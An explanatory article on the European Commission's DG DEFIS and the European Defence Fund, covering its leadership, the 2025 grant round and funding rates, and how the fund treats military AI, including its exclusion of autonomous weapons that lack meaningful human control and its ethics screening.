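# DG DEFIS, the European Commission department that runs the European Defence Fund

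## What DG DEFIS is, who leads it and how it is staffed

The Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space (DG DEFIS) is the European Commission department responsible for EU policy on the defence industry and for the EU's space programme. It began work in January 2020. On the defence side, it runs the European Defence Fund, a programme for 2021–2027 that co-finances military research and development by groups of companies and institutes from several countries, including work on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Since 2023 the department has also handled EU money for ammunition production and for joint purchasing by member states, and in 2025 the EU added a defence loan scheme worth up to €150 billion. The department works through funding and rules for industry, and has no soldiers or say over where European armies are deployed.

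The Commission is the EU's executive. Its twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, take decisions together, and directorates-general do the work beneath them. Euractiv, in *La direction générale de l'énergie en sous-effectif après une vague de transferts*, likens directorates-general to the ministries of a national government. The comparison holds for most purposes but is weakest at the top, because the President of the Commission assigns commissioners their portfolios in mission letters, as Ursula von der Leyen did under the European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024). A President can therefore create a defence portfolio, or dissolve a predecessor's, without a treaty change.

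The director-general, a career official who works under the commissioner, runs the department day to day and answers for its spending. Each year the director-general signs a declaration on how the department has used its money, as part of an annual activity report. A deputy may share the work. Directors rank below them, and each runs a directorate made up of several units. Most directorates-general have fewer than ten directors, according to Euractiv, and their pay starts at about €19,000 a month before bonuses. Commissioners compete for directors, and the energy department was left with only one after von der Leyen and other parts of the Commission hired the rest.

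Officials in a unit draft the proposal for a new spending programme, and the director-general approves it and sends it to the commissioner. The commissioner then has to win over the other commissioners, because they can only adopt proposals collectively. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the ministers of the member states) usually then turn the proposal into law, often with large changes. Once the programme exists, the officials run it. For the European Defence Fund, they draft a work programme every year, and representatives of the member states vote on it.

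### Why there is an industry department and no defence ministry

The Treaty on European Union covers foreign policy and defence, where governments decide, generally by unanimity. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers the internal market and the economy, where the Commission has much more power. *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) places the EU's defence industry instruments, including the European Defence Fund, under the second treaty. Legally, these instruments are industrial policy. They let the Commission encourage governments to research, develop and produce weapons together, while each government keeps the right to set its own defence priorities.

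The same division applies to funding. Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union in principle keeps the cost of operations with military or defence implications out of the EU budget. Governments that send troops on an EU mission pay most of the cost themselves. They also share a fund outside the budget, the European Peace Facility, which has €17 billion for 2021–2027, about two thirds of it for Ukraine.

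The EU budget can help a company enlarge a plant that makes artillery shells, because that is support for industry. But when a government gives shells from its own stocks to Ukraine, the Peace Facility reimburses it.

The Commission also has no part in the EU's nearest equivalent to a defence alliance. Under Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, a member state attacked on its own territory can call on the others, which must aid it by all the means in their power. This obligation falls on national governments, which also control the armed forces that would meet it. France is the only country to have invoked the clause, after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. Governments have discussed how it would work more seriously since March 2026, when drones targeted Cyprus during the war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

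The treaties set out these limits fairly clearly, but the Court of Auditors adds that governments may task and invite the Commission to take further initiatives in defence. They have done so repeatedly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Commission's room for action thus depends a good deal on what governments want from it in a given year, and the department has grown because they wanted the Commission to do more.

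DG DEFIS also had a real industrial problem to work on, because national champions dominate Europe's arms industry and sell mainly to their home governments. In 2021 member states bought only around 18% of their defence equipment jointly, against a benchmark of 35%, and spent about 7% of their defence research and technology money jointly, against a benchmark of 20%. They set these non-binding benchmarks themselves in 2007. The European Parliament's research service estimates that the lack of common action costs between €18 billion and €57 billion a year, but a range that wide supports little more than the view that there is waste. It is also hard to tell whether EU programmes have helped, because member states have supplied incomplete figures on joint purchasing since 2022.

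The EU has allocated €11.3 billion to defence-related programmes for 2021 to 2027, or roughly €1.6 billion a year. Member states' own defence budgets came to €418 billion in 2025 alone. The Commission's grants therefore amount to well under one percent of what governments spend, and it can hope to change their behaviour only by making cooperation cheaper than acting alone. The €150 billion in loans is a much larger sum, but governments have to repay it.

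Three other actors handle the parts of EU defence policy that DG DEFIS does not. The High Representative, currently the former Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, conducts the EU's foreign and security policy and chairs the meetings of foreign and defence ministers. She is also a vice-president of the Commission, so her role spans the treaties' division between foreign and security policy and the Commission's responsibilities. She heads the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which includes a military staff and supports missions abroad. Kallas named Kajsa Ollongren, a former Dutch defence minister, as the EEAS's secretary general from 1 September 2026 (EEAS, *High Representative Kaja Kallas announces senior nominations*).

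Kallas also heads the European Defence Agency (EDA). Governments founded the agency in 2004 and fund it outside the EU budget, and it works for them under the authority of the Council. The agency's *EDA delivers value for Member States* (2026) lists five core tasks, from identifying shared priorities and supporting joint innovation to pooling orders and speaking for the armed forces at EU level. Together with the EEAS, the agency also provides the secretariat of Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework under which 26 governments make binding commitments to develop military capabilities together. PESCO had produced 83 joint projects by 2025, of which 74 were still running.

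Broadly, governments and the European Defence Agency work out what armies need and the department pays industry to develop it, but the agency's and department's roles overlap. The treaty passage that opens the agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives it a role in any measure needed to "strengthen the industrial and technological base of the defence sector". The European Commission's *Defence Industry and Space* describes the department's purpose in nearly the same terms. The two also work on the same projects. According to the agency's *Annual reports*, it supported 42 European Defence Fund projects in 2025, with a combined value of over €300 million. The overlap has become a source of friction as the sums have grown. Euronews (2026) reported in June that the Commission was increasingly involving itself in foreign policy too, at the expense of the EEAS.

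### From Breton to Kubilius

Before 2020 the Commission had no department for defence. Its internal market department, DG GROW, handled the defence industry and the space programme, among other things, until DG DEFIS took over both. Up to 2021 the EU had allocated only €590 million to defence, through two trial programmes that preceded the European Defence Fund.

Von der Leyen planned the new department in 2019, for her first term as President, and intended to place it under the French commissioner-designate, Sylvie Goulard, as part of a broad internal market portfolio. In *MEPs concerned with peace should worry*, the campaign group ENAAT urged members of the European Parliament to question Goulard about the arms industry's influence and what such a department would mean for peace. Parliament rejected Goulard that October, largely over the alleged misuse of EU funds and her outside work.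 The portfolio went to another French nominee, Thierry Breton, who was the commissioner in charge when the department opened in January 2020.

Breton was responsible for the whole internal market, including the regulation of large technology companies, for which he became much better known. He resigned in September 2024 after repeated clashes with von der Leyen, who then divided his portfolio. She gave industrial strategy to Stéphane Séjourné of France and created a separate defence and space portfolio for Andrius Kubilius. Kubilius, a former prime minister of Lithuania and, as Semafor noted, a staunch supporter of Ukraine, took office in December 2024 as the first Commissioner for Defence and Space.

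Despite his title, Kubilius has no authority over armed forces under the EU treaties. In her mission letter, von der Leyen gave him two tasks of planning and industrial policy, which were to prepare a white paper on European defence with the High Representative within the first 100 days and to work towards a single market for defence products. The white paper followed in March 2025 and set out ways for governments to work together to close gaps in their capabilities by 2030. Semafor presented the new post as a move to shore up the EU's eastern borders. Finabel (2025), an organisation through which European armies work on operating together, called it one of the great political innovations of von der Leyen's second term, but also described a Commission that has become more presidential. On that reading, a separate defence commissioner strengthens the President at least as much as defence.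 The two accounts are compatible, and the way portfolios are created gives some support to Finabel's.

The department's space budget is larger than its defence budget. The 2021 regulation on the EU space programme set aside €14.88 billion for 2021–2027, more than the EU has allocated to all its defence-related programmes over the same years. About €9 billion of it goes to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and to EGNOS, which makes satellite positioning more accurate and reliable over Europe. Copernicus, which observes the Earth from orbit, receives about €5.4 billion. The department shares the work with the member states, the EU's own space agency (EUSPA), the European Space Agency and the weather satellite organisation EUMETSAT. It also writes rules for space activities and supports young space companies through a scheme called CASSINI. A third constellation, IRIS², is meant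 to give governments secure communications, and it links the department's civilian and military work more closely.

### Senior officials and staff

In November 2025 the European Commission listed Timo Pesonen as the department's director-general and Herald Ruijters as his deputy. Pesonen already held the post when Kubilius became commissioner in December 2024, but it is less certain that he still holds it at the end of 2026. On 31 August, La Lettre's *Von der Leyen ally tipped to join EU Commission's defence industry directorate* (2026) reported that a German managing director of the EEAS, a former adviser to von der Leyen, was likely to move to the department soon. That forecast does not establish that she became director-general or that Pesonen left. The Commission issued a new organisation chart for the department on 16 September, but this could reflect a change at any level. Pesonen and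 Ruijters are therefore the safest names to give, as of November 2025.

In January 2026 the Commission appointed Tomasz Husak as director for defence policy, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission appoints new director at DG DEFIS* (2026). He took over Directorate A on 16 February. According to his profile for the conference BIOSPAIN 2025, Husak came to the Commission from the Polish foreign ministry in 2014 and until 2019 ran the private office of the commissioner for the internal market and industry, whose department then held the defence and space files. He later worked in the team of Sauli Niinistö, the former Finnish president who advised von der Leyen on preparedness, and handled relations with the two space agencies before his promotion. In September 2023 the Commission chose Christoph Kautz as director for satellite navigation and Earth observation, according to Agence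 Europe's *Four new directors appointed to several Directorates-General*. Kautz, a German, had led the unit for secure connectivity and space surveillance. Both men were promoted from within the department, which suggests that it now develops at least some of its own specialists.

More reorganisation may come. Von der Leyen has asked the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, to review how the whole Commission is organised, with recommendations due by the end of 2026.

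For staff below the directors, the Commission publishes a quarterly statistical bulletin that counts people by department and breaks the figures down by grade, nationality and type of post. The department plans its resources for the year ahead in a management plan and reports on their use in an annual activity report. The management plan was dated 19 March in 2026, and the European Commission's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) came out on 16 June.

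Alongside its permanent officials, the department uses seconded national experts, who are civil servants or officers whose governments keep paying their salaries while they work in Brussels. In spring 2026 it was advertising for experts in two of its units, for two-year terms, with a Commission allowance on top of their salaries. Secondment gives a young department access to knowledge that sits mostly in national ministries and armed forces. But an expert who returns to a defence ministry after two years takes the experience along, and in the meantime the department has people on loan from governments whose countries' companies compete for its grants.

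The €11.3 billion for 2021–2027 is about nineteen times what the EU had allocated to defence before, though over a longer period, and the loans come on top. This growth does not by itself leave DG DEFIS short of staff. A single loan agreement with a government can cover billions, whereas for each grant officials have to organise an evaluation, check who owns the companies, negotiate an agreement and then follow the project for years. The number of staff per open grant agreement would therefore be a much better test of whether staffing has kept up than the number per euro. If there is a strain, it should appear first in the European Defence Fund, which has dozens of new projects every year.

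## How the department ran the fund's 2025 round of grants

The European Defence Fund's 2025 round takes almost two years. The Commission adopted the work programme on 29 January 2025, opened the calls for proposals on 18 February, closed them in October and announced the winners on 15 April 2026. According to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects*, the Commission aimed to finalise the grant agreements before the end of 2026.

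### How governments choose the topics

Governments start from the Capability Development Plan, a list of military needs that they agree through the European Defence Agency. The plan is too broad to determine what to fund in a given year, so governments propose their own topics, many more than the budget can cover. The department works with them to cut these to about 30, and national experts and the agency help specify what each product should be able to do. In the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), officials describe choosing the topics as the hardest part of preparing a work programme. The number of meetings fell from 20 for the 2021 programme to six for the 2025 programme, largely because an indicative multi-year plan now gives everyone an idea of what is coming.

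The department drafts the work programme, but the Commission cannot adopt it until the programme committee has voted in favour. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the fund, requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. In many other EU programmes, the Commission may go ahead if a committee reaches no majority for or against a proposal, but the fund's spending needs governments' approval. The European Defence Agency attends as an observer, and the European External Action Service also assists.

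The 2025 programme covered 31 topics, including military radars, underwater warfare, small surveillance satellites and AI systems that can hold a dialogue with military staff.

### Who could apply

An application normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries, and they cannot all belong to the same group. Feasibility studies and projects on disruptive technologies are exempt. The eligible countries are the member states and those associated with the fund, and Norway was the only associated country at the time. An amendment added Ukraine to the eligible countries in December 2025, after the calls had closed.

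Participants must do the work in these countries and have their management there. A company controlled by an outside government or company, such as the European subsidiary of an American company, can take part only if its host country approves guarantees that the controlling party cannot obstruct the work, see sensitive information or control the results. National authorities therefore do much of the vetting, and the Commission tells the committee which companies it has accepted on this basis. In the 2021–2023 rounds, 24% of projects had at least one participant with such foreign ties, to countries including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Türkiye.

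For development projects, which turn a technology into a product, national authorities must also confirm in writing, from the prototype stage onwards, that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. These letters do not oblige anyone to buy. Some companies told the Commission they doubted that armed forces would order their products even if the products met every requirement.

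### What the fund pays for a prototype

The fund can pay the full eligible cost of research, studies and design. It pays up to 80% for testing and certification, but only 20% for building a prototype. A consortium can raise these rates for development work with three bonuses:

- Ten percentage points if the project belongs to PESCO, the framework for joint capability projects.
- Ten points if at least 15% of the costs go to mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with no more than 3,000 staff.
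- A variable bonus if at least 10% of the costs go to small and medium-sized firms. Each percent that goes to such firms in countries where the consortium has no larger member adds two points. Each percent for firms in the larger members' own countries adds one point, up to five.

Together the bonuses cannot exceed 35 percentage points, so the fund pays at most 55% of a prototype's eligible costs. If those costs are €10 million, the fund pays up to €5.5 million.

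| Case | Rate | The fund pays | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20% | €2 million | €8 million |
| PESCO project | 30% | €3 million | €7 million |
| PESCO project with €1 million for small firms in other countries | 50% | €5 million | €5 million |
| All bonuses, at the cap | 55% | €5.5 million | €4.5 million |

The rest has to come from governments or the participants' own resources. The rate is deliberately low because a government that has helped pay for a prototype has more reason to buy the finished product. The Commission expects little private money and has exempted national contributions from the usual limits on state aid.

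Co-financing is the weakest part of the design. Applicants only have to declare that the remaining money will come, and companies told the Commission that no EU-funded defence project had all of it in place when the grant was signed. Some projects still did not have all of it several years later, which is hardest on small firms and research institutes. Governments usually want a memorandum of understanding with each other before they pay, which takes more than two years to reach. They often disagree about intellectual property, which the fund leaves with the companies, but governments that contribute tend to want rights over the results. The problem is also growing, as the share of project costs that the fund does not cover rose from 12% in the 2021 round to 29% in the 2023 round, when more projects reached the prototype stage.

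### Scoring and selection

The European Union's regulation lets the department hand the management of projects to another body, but not their selection. The department's officials check whether each proposal is admissible and eligible, and outside experts then help to judge its quality and screen it for ethical problems. The department used 150 of these experts for the 2023 round. Each needs a security clearance, which excludes some former defence staff who now work freelance and whose clearance has lapsed. Experts may not have the same nationality as the leader of the consortium they are assessing, and the Commission keeps their names secret.

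The experts assess technical excellence, innovation, competitiveness, the contribution to European autonomy, the quality of the plan, and whether a project creates new cooperation across borders. This last criterion counts double and, together with the bonuses, encourages applicants to add partners. Some consortia have more than 50 partners, and when the grant is small they can spend much of it on coordination. The European Commission points out in its evaluation that subcontractors would count equally towards the score and the bonuses, so applicants could manage with fewer full partners.

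Once the experts have finished, the Commission drafts an award decision. Governments, which have already approved the topics in the work programme, then vote in the programme committee on whether to approve the winners, under the same rules as before.

### The results

The 2025 calls attracted 410 proposals, according to the European Commission's *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025). This was 38% more than the 297 in the previous round, according to the Commission's *Commission mobilises €910 million to boost European defence and close capability gaps* (2025). The Commission selected 57 of the 410, a success rate of 14%, compared with 21% in the 2024 round and an average of 32% in the three rounds before that.

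The number of proposals proves the fund's appeal, as the Commission says, but losing bids are expensive. A contractor estimated from interviews that an average consortium spends around €500,000 on its application. That figure is probably much too high for the many small projects. Even at €100,000 each, the 353 unsuccessful proposals of 2025 would have cost their applicants about €35 million.

The winning projects involve 634 organisations, with an average of 18 per project from nine countries, according to the European Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*. Small and medium-sized firms make up 38% of the organisations, or about 240, and receive 21% of the money, down from 27% in the 2024 round. The fund also moved towards development, giving €675 million to 32 development projects and €332 million to 25 research projects, whereas most projects in 2024 were for research. This shift means more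 prototypes, so consortia have to find more money from other sources.

The two sums add up to €1.007 billion, but the Commission put the round at €1.07 billion in its press release. The higher figure is close to the €1.065 billion available under the calls. The Commission selected two more projects in a separate decision, which may account for some of the difference.

The round prioritised drones, autonomy and cooperation with Ukraine, according to Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026). One selected project, AETHER, is to design a stealthy long-range drone. Another, FAMOUS3, continues armoured-vehicle work that received €9 million from one of the fund's predecessors and €95 million in the 2021 round. In a review of the fund's first five years, Fiott (2026) finds that France, Italy, Germany and Spain dominate participation but smaller states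 are increasingly active.

Some counts give about 225 projects "supported" by the fund since 2021, while others give 281 "selected". The European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025) counted 224 funded projects in December 2025, before the latest results added 57 and brought the total to 281.

The fund's budget was originally about €8 billion. The EU then took out €400 million for the IRIS² satellites, €270 million for the two emergency instruments of 2023 and €1.5 billion for EDIP, the newer defence industry programme. It also added €1.5 billion for strategic technologies, leaving €7.3 billion. The regulation still shows €9.45 billion because legislators wrote in the addition but not the deductions.

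### Grant agreements, monitoring and payment

After the award, the department and each consortium negotiate a grant agreement. The governments involved decide how participants must protect classified information, and the department checks who owns the companies. In the 2024 round, for example, the Commission announced the results in May 2025 and was still signing agreements that December, according to the European Commission's *European Defence Fund* (2025). The department has become much faster at evaluating proposals, but signing now takes longer.

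| Round | Days from closing date to result | Days from result to signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 223 | 147 | 370 |
| 2022 | 211 | 175 | 386 |
| 2023 | 176 | 213 | 389 |

To speed up evaluation, the department moved the ownership checks to the later stage, where it only has to do them for the winners. This saves work overall, but it also moves some of the delay to that stage, so part of the apparent gain may only reflect where the time is counted.

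The department manages most projects itself. Of the 162 projects from the first three rounds, it entrusted 29, worth €625 million, to the European Defence Agency, which takes on specialised research, and OCCAR, an organisation through which several European governments run joint arms programmes. The agency's fee averages 3% of the EU money in a project, and OCCAR's averages 1.4%. Since 2021 the department has begun to decide on such transfers when it prepares the work programme, to give the other body time to get ready.

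Projects last about three years on average, so each new round adds to those already under way. The average project officer in the department looked after 5.5 projects in 2021 and seven in 2023, while the money per officer rose from €19 million to €51 million. The Commission treats these figures as a sign of productivity, and they may be, compared with other EU programmes. But they also show that staffing has not kept up with the number of grants, and project officers told the evaluators that monitoring needed more people and better software.

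The department usually pays by reimbursing costs after officials have checked the work and the accounts. For smaller projects, it increasingly agrees a lump sum in advance and pays it out as the consortium completes each part. If governments have appointed a project manager, the department must consult that manager before it pays. It does not always see everything it pays for, because it has accepted security arrangements that give it no automatic access to a project's documents and results. Its project officers described this as a considerable challenge.

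### How well the department manages the fund

The department inherited much of its method from two trial programmes. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research funded 18 research projects, 15 of them managed by the European Defence Agency. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme had €500 million for development. In April 2023 the European Court of Auditors published a report on the Preparatory Action that criticised delays and the lack of a long-term strategy. It recommended that the Commission sign grants sooner after a call closes than it had under that programme. Since 2021 the time between the two has grown slightly, as the table above shows. In 2026 the Court still saw no effective top-down planning of defence at EU level, and warned that this could lead to duplication and lasting gaps.

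The interim evaluation of June 2025 is far more favourable. The Commission's staff concluded that the fund was effective, efficient and on track to meet its longer-term objectives. They drew on the department's own data, contributions from around 330 organisations and an economic model. But none of the fund's projects had finished, and the regulation sets no baseline or target for measuring progress. The evaluators also asked recipients about patents but got no answers. Most of the praise comes from companies and institutes that receive the grants, or from governments whose industries do.

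Some of the figures are also weaker evidence of the fund's success than they seem. The Commission puts the fund's cost efficiency at about 90%, but this is only the share of the money left after subtracting the cost of running the programme and applying to it. It doesn't measure whether the weapons the fund pays for are useful. The economic model projects up to 32,000 additional jobs in 2030, but this is a forecast and doesn't measure the fund's effect on defence.

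In the evaluation, the Commission estimates that joint spending on defence research and technology rose from €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025. The fund provided €300 million of the 2025 total, while joint spending from other sources rose only from €250 million to €280 million. The fund's own money therefore accounts for most of the increase, and there is little sign so far that the fund has persuaded governments to put in more of theirs.

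The evidence on financial management is better. In 2025 the Commission's Internal Audit Service examined how the department manages the fund's projects and checks interim payments. According to the European Commission's *Annual report to the Discharge Authority on internal audits* (2026), the auditors found the controls adequate and effective and made no recommendations. This is a good result and not a routine one, since in the same year the service found a critical problem in how another part of the Commission awarded innovation grants. However, the audit came early in the fund's life, because the first reports and payment requests from its 2021 projects arrived only in 2024. It also examined whether the department pays correctly for agreed work, not whether an army could use the result.

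The service was less satisfied with the department's IT security. It found the arrangements sound overall but identified one "very important" issue, which covered out-of-date security plans, poorly defined recovery needs and a lack of formal procedures for incidents and user access. Only eight of ten systems had current security plans. The department had also delayed a mandatory penetration test (a simulated attack to find weaknesses) on DEFEND-S, the software it uses to evaluate proposals to the fund. This software handles the plans of much of Europe's arms industry. The auditors reported no breach, and the department had earned a "low risk, high maturity" rating in the Commission's yearly security assessments in 2023 and 2024. The department agreed an action plan in January 2026, which is expected to be completed by September.

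### What armed forces have received

At a hearing on 4 June 2026, members of the European Parliament asked François Arbault, a director in the department, what deployable systems the fund had produced. The interim evaluation gives some examples, but the clearest began in the trial programmes. Ukrainian forces use an unmanned ground vehicle from the iMUGS project to clear mines, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The Belgian and Dutch navies have ordered 12 minehunting ships that will carry unmanned systems developed partly with EU money.

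Most of the fund's own projects are still at the planning or prototype stage. The fund has put €215 million into a European patrol corvette, a small warship, and by November 2024 France, Italy, Spain and Greece had formally expressed interest in buying it. Half of the governments that answered the Commission's questionnaire said they were already buying results from the fund or the trial programmes, or were likely to soon. The other half said it was too early to tell.

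The fund's earliest projects began in 2023, and complex military equipment often takes a decade or more to develop, so it would be unfair to expect many finished weapons yet. Soon, though, development time will no longer be enough to explain their absence. The fairest test will be how many of the more than 50 prototypes the Commission expects from the fund lead to orders, which depend on defence ministries. The Commission has until the end of 2031 to publish its final evaluation.

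## How the fund pays for military AI and what it refuses to pay for

The 2025 work programme includes a technological challenge, in which several teams build rival systems and a separate organiser tests them all in the same way. The teams build privacy-preserving human-AI dialogue systems, which are chatbots that armed forces can use without giving away sensitive information. One topic in the programme funds the teams and another funds the organiser, with a joint budget of €27 million, according to the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025*.

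The call text, reproduced on the funding portal FASI, lists possible uses that include intelligence, strategic planning, tactical operations and the support of equipment over its lifetime. Chatbots still present false information as fact, so the Commission wants an objective comparison to build trust in them. The organiser sets up a common test environment and runs evaluation campaigns in which every team with a grant must take part. The grants pay teams for their work rather than for winning. The value of the challenge will depend heavily on how closely the tests resemble real staff work. A system that answers accurately from a tidy set of documents may still mislead an officer whose reports are incomplete or contradict each other.

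A research topic on the risk, robustness and resilience of autonomous vehicles in military operations deals with a different weakness. Any self-driving car faces bad weather and careless drivers, but a military vehicle may also face an enemy who jams its signals, tampers with its software or tries to fool its sensors. The Commission put the topic in its cyber category, which suggests it had such attacks in mind. The category had €54 million for this topic and a development topic on cyber defence, and the Commission's factsheet does not break down the sum. Such research should make the vehicles safer and commanders more willing to use them.

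The European Commission put the dialogue challenge at nearly €27 million in its overview of the results, but did not name the winners under either topic there. It publishes separate factsheets on the individual projects.

### Drones and the missing total for AI

By June 2026 the fund had put far more into drones, €921 million through 29 topics since 2021. That is about 18% of the €5 billion or so in grants from the first five rounds, if the two figures cover the same period. The drone total doesn't show how much went to AI, because drones range from remotely piloted aircraft to machines that navigate and find targets by themselves.

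The fund's budget does not show exactly how much goes to AI. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that the fund has no fixed allocation for any technology and that AI counts as an enabler, something that improves other products. AI and autonomy therefore appear throughout the 2025 programme. For example, autonomous evacuation of the wounded comes under medical support, and drone-based munitions come under ground combat.

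It is also hard to say which projects count as military AI. In *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the Barcelona peace research centre Centre Delàs, Brunet (2024) examined six large projects from the 2021 round and found that four involved AI. Those four received about €305 million in total, all from budgets for naval, land or air combat. In two of them, the patrol corvette and the armoured vehicles of FAMOUS2, AI was only an option for tasks such as managing data and assessing threats. In EICACS, a project on combining crewed aircraft and drones in combat, engineers are working out how to validate safety-critical AI functions. The €305 million is therefore far too high as a figure for AI spending, but a count limited to topics with AI in the title would leave out the work on fighter aircraft.

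### The exclusion of certain autonomous weapons

Under Article 10(6) of the European Union's regulation, the fund may not support the development of products that international law prohibits. It also may not support the development of autonomous weapons that can kill if they leave people no way to exercise "meaningful human control" over the choice of a target and the decision to attack it. This second rule applies only to weapons "carrying out strikes against humans". The fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

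The legislators added a separate rule, and from this Turek (2024) concludes in *The European Defence Fund* that they did not think existing international law gave enough guidance. Turek, a lawyer, wrote the paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. She describes the regulation as the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

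The ban on funding autonomous weapons became narrower before it was adopted. The Commission's proposal mentioned these weapons only in the preamble. Parliament then added a ban on funding weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. In the final text, "individual targets" became "humans", so the ban does not cover weapons that attack only equipment. The legislators also inserted the words "the possibility for", so a weapon can qualify for funding if human control is possible, whether or not anyone exercises it.

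The preamble also ties eligibility to developments in international law, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* shows. If a treaty banned more kinds of autonomous weapon, the fund would have to stop supporting them, without any change to the regulation. But the exclusion applies only to the fund's own spending, so a member state can still develop the same weapon with its own money. The regulation also has no provision for repayment if a company later removes the operator from a system it developed with a grant.

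### Applying the exclusion to hypothetical weapons

A drone that proposes targets to an operator would normally qualify for funding, because a person decides whether to strike. But an operator who has ten seconds for each target and sees only the machine's label has little control over the strikes they approve. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which is known as automation bias. The regulation sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for what the operator must be able to see, so the reviewers would have to judge whether both are adequate.

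An interceptor that fires on incoming missiles without approval is much easier to fund. Nobody is aboard a missile, so shooting it down is not a strike against humans, and the exception for defensive countermeasures would probably cover the interceptor anyway. Automating the decision also makes sense because a very fast missile may leave too little time for anyone to approve a shot. The fund already supports two projects on intercepting hypersonic missiles, HYDEF and HYDIS2, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025).

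The exception is harder to interpret when the attackers are people. The exclusion does not apply to missiles and other targets with nobody aboard, so an exception covering only those would be unnecessary. One could therefore argue that the exception permits an automatic gun that defends a base against soldiers on foot. The more natural reading seems to be that the legislators only wanted to remove any doubt about missile defence. The regulation does not define a countermeasure or a defensive purpose.

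A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. If it selects people by itself and no operator can step in, the fund cannot pay for it. If the manufacturer adds a mode in which an operator confirms each target, human control becomes possible, and on a literal reading the munition might qualify even if soldiers usually switch the mode off. Brunet quotes a stricter test that Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed at a UN meeting in 2018. It would require designers to make a weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control, so the munition with the optional mode would fail.

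A munition that searches for tanks is also hard to classify, because tanks have crews. Turek discusses the rule mainly as a limit on weapons that use sensors and a profile of what a person looks like to target people. If that is what "strikes against humans" means, the exclusion doesn't cover an anti-tank munition, even one that needs no approval to kill the crew.

Much of what the fund supports is not a weapon. Ukrainian forces use autonomous surveillance and threat recognition from AI4DEF, a project that began in one of the trial programmes. Engineers could build similar software into a munition. The exclusion applies to the development of weapons, but its wording does not settle how reviewers should treat a component that could be used in either a permitted or an excluded weapon.

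### How the ethics screening works

Applicants first assess their own proposal by filling in a questionnaire on subjects ranging from personal data to AI. According to Turek, the Commission's guidelines require a team working on an AI weapon to state which functions will be automated or autonomous and whether these could make the weapon indiscriminate (broadly, unable to distinguish military targets from civilians). If the AI supports human decisions, the team must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

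Commission officials then screen the proposal with the help of outside experts, who should include people with recognised expertise in defence ethics. The reviewers can clear the proposal with or without conditions. If they withhold clearance, it goes to a fuller ethics assessment. The Commission must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. It must complete the screening before it signs the grant agreement, and it writes any conditions into that agreement. Participants must also get any approvals they need from national or local ethics committees before the relevant work starts.

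The screening matters more because the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers most of these projects. A military targeting system therefore does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk civilian systems on risk management, documentation and human oversight. International humanitarian law still binds the armed forces that use it, and governments have duties to review new weapons. At EU level, however, the fund's screening is the main ethical check on such a project. The guidelines require applicants to plan for ethical risks during and after deployment, but by then a company owns the system and an army is using it, and the Commission's leverage comes from a grant that ends after a few years.

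For AI, the Commission relies on its own ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which are voluntary unless a contract makes them binding. It told members of the European Parliament that EPIIC, a project on fighter cockpits, would comply with the guidelines and that EICACS was applying the accompanying checklist. Brunet considers this insufficient because AI systems are not fully reliable, reproducible or explainable, which also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for civilian deaths. He wants independent, non-military experts and civilian ethics committees to examine every AI system in the fund's projects.

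### What is public about the results

The European Commission reported in its interim evaluation that 142 proposals from the 2021–2023 rounds had gone through ethics screening and that six had needed a full assessment. These totals do not show how many proposals received conditions, what the conditions were or how the six assessments ended. The Commission has not published screening results for individual projects, although the regulation requires it to make the ethics procedures as transparent as possible. It confirmed to members of Parliament that EPIIC's grant came with ethical recommendations and conditions, and said it had not rejected any proposal that had received conditional clearance.

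The figure of 142 is lower than the 162 projects that won grants in those rounds, even though the regulation requires screening before any grant agreement. The Commission may have counted only proposals whose self-assessment raised an ethical issue, but it does not explain the difference where it gives the figure.

Six full assessments out of 142 is about 4%, which could mean that reviewers are lenient or that few proposals raise serious problems. Governments choose the topics and companies know the exclusion in advance, so a weapon that plainly breaks the rule is unlikely to reach the reviewers. The borderline cases would be much more informative, but the public has no details about them.

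ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* describes the group's May 2024 request to the department for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the first two rounds. According to Brunet, officials treated this as a request for four general documents, one of which was already public. They refused to release the other three, arguing that disclosure would seriously undermine the Commission's decision-making. ENAAT appealed, citing the public interest in new weapons, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General overruled the department. The three documents were the fund's evaluation methodology and two guidance notes on international humanitarian law. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references, and none was a review of an actual project.

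Brunet also calls the screening a box-ticking exercise that relies on what applicants say about themselves. The Commission responds that every proposal undergoes an ethics review and that the projects it funds comply with international law. Outside experts can challenge a self-assessment, so "box-ticking" may be unfair to them, but the public can't tell how often they do without access to the reviews. Brunet's report opposes the fund as a whole, which is a reason for caution about its broader conclusions but not about its account of the documents.

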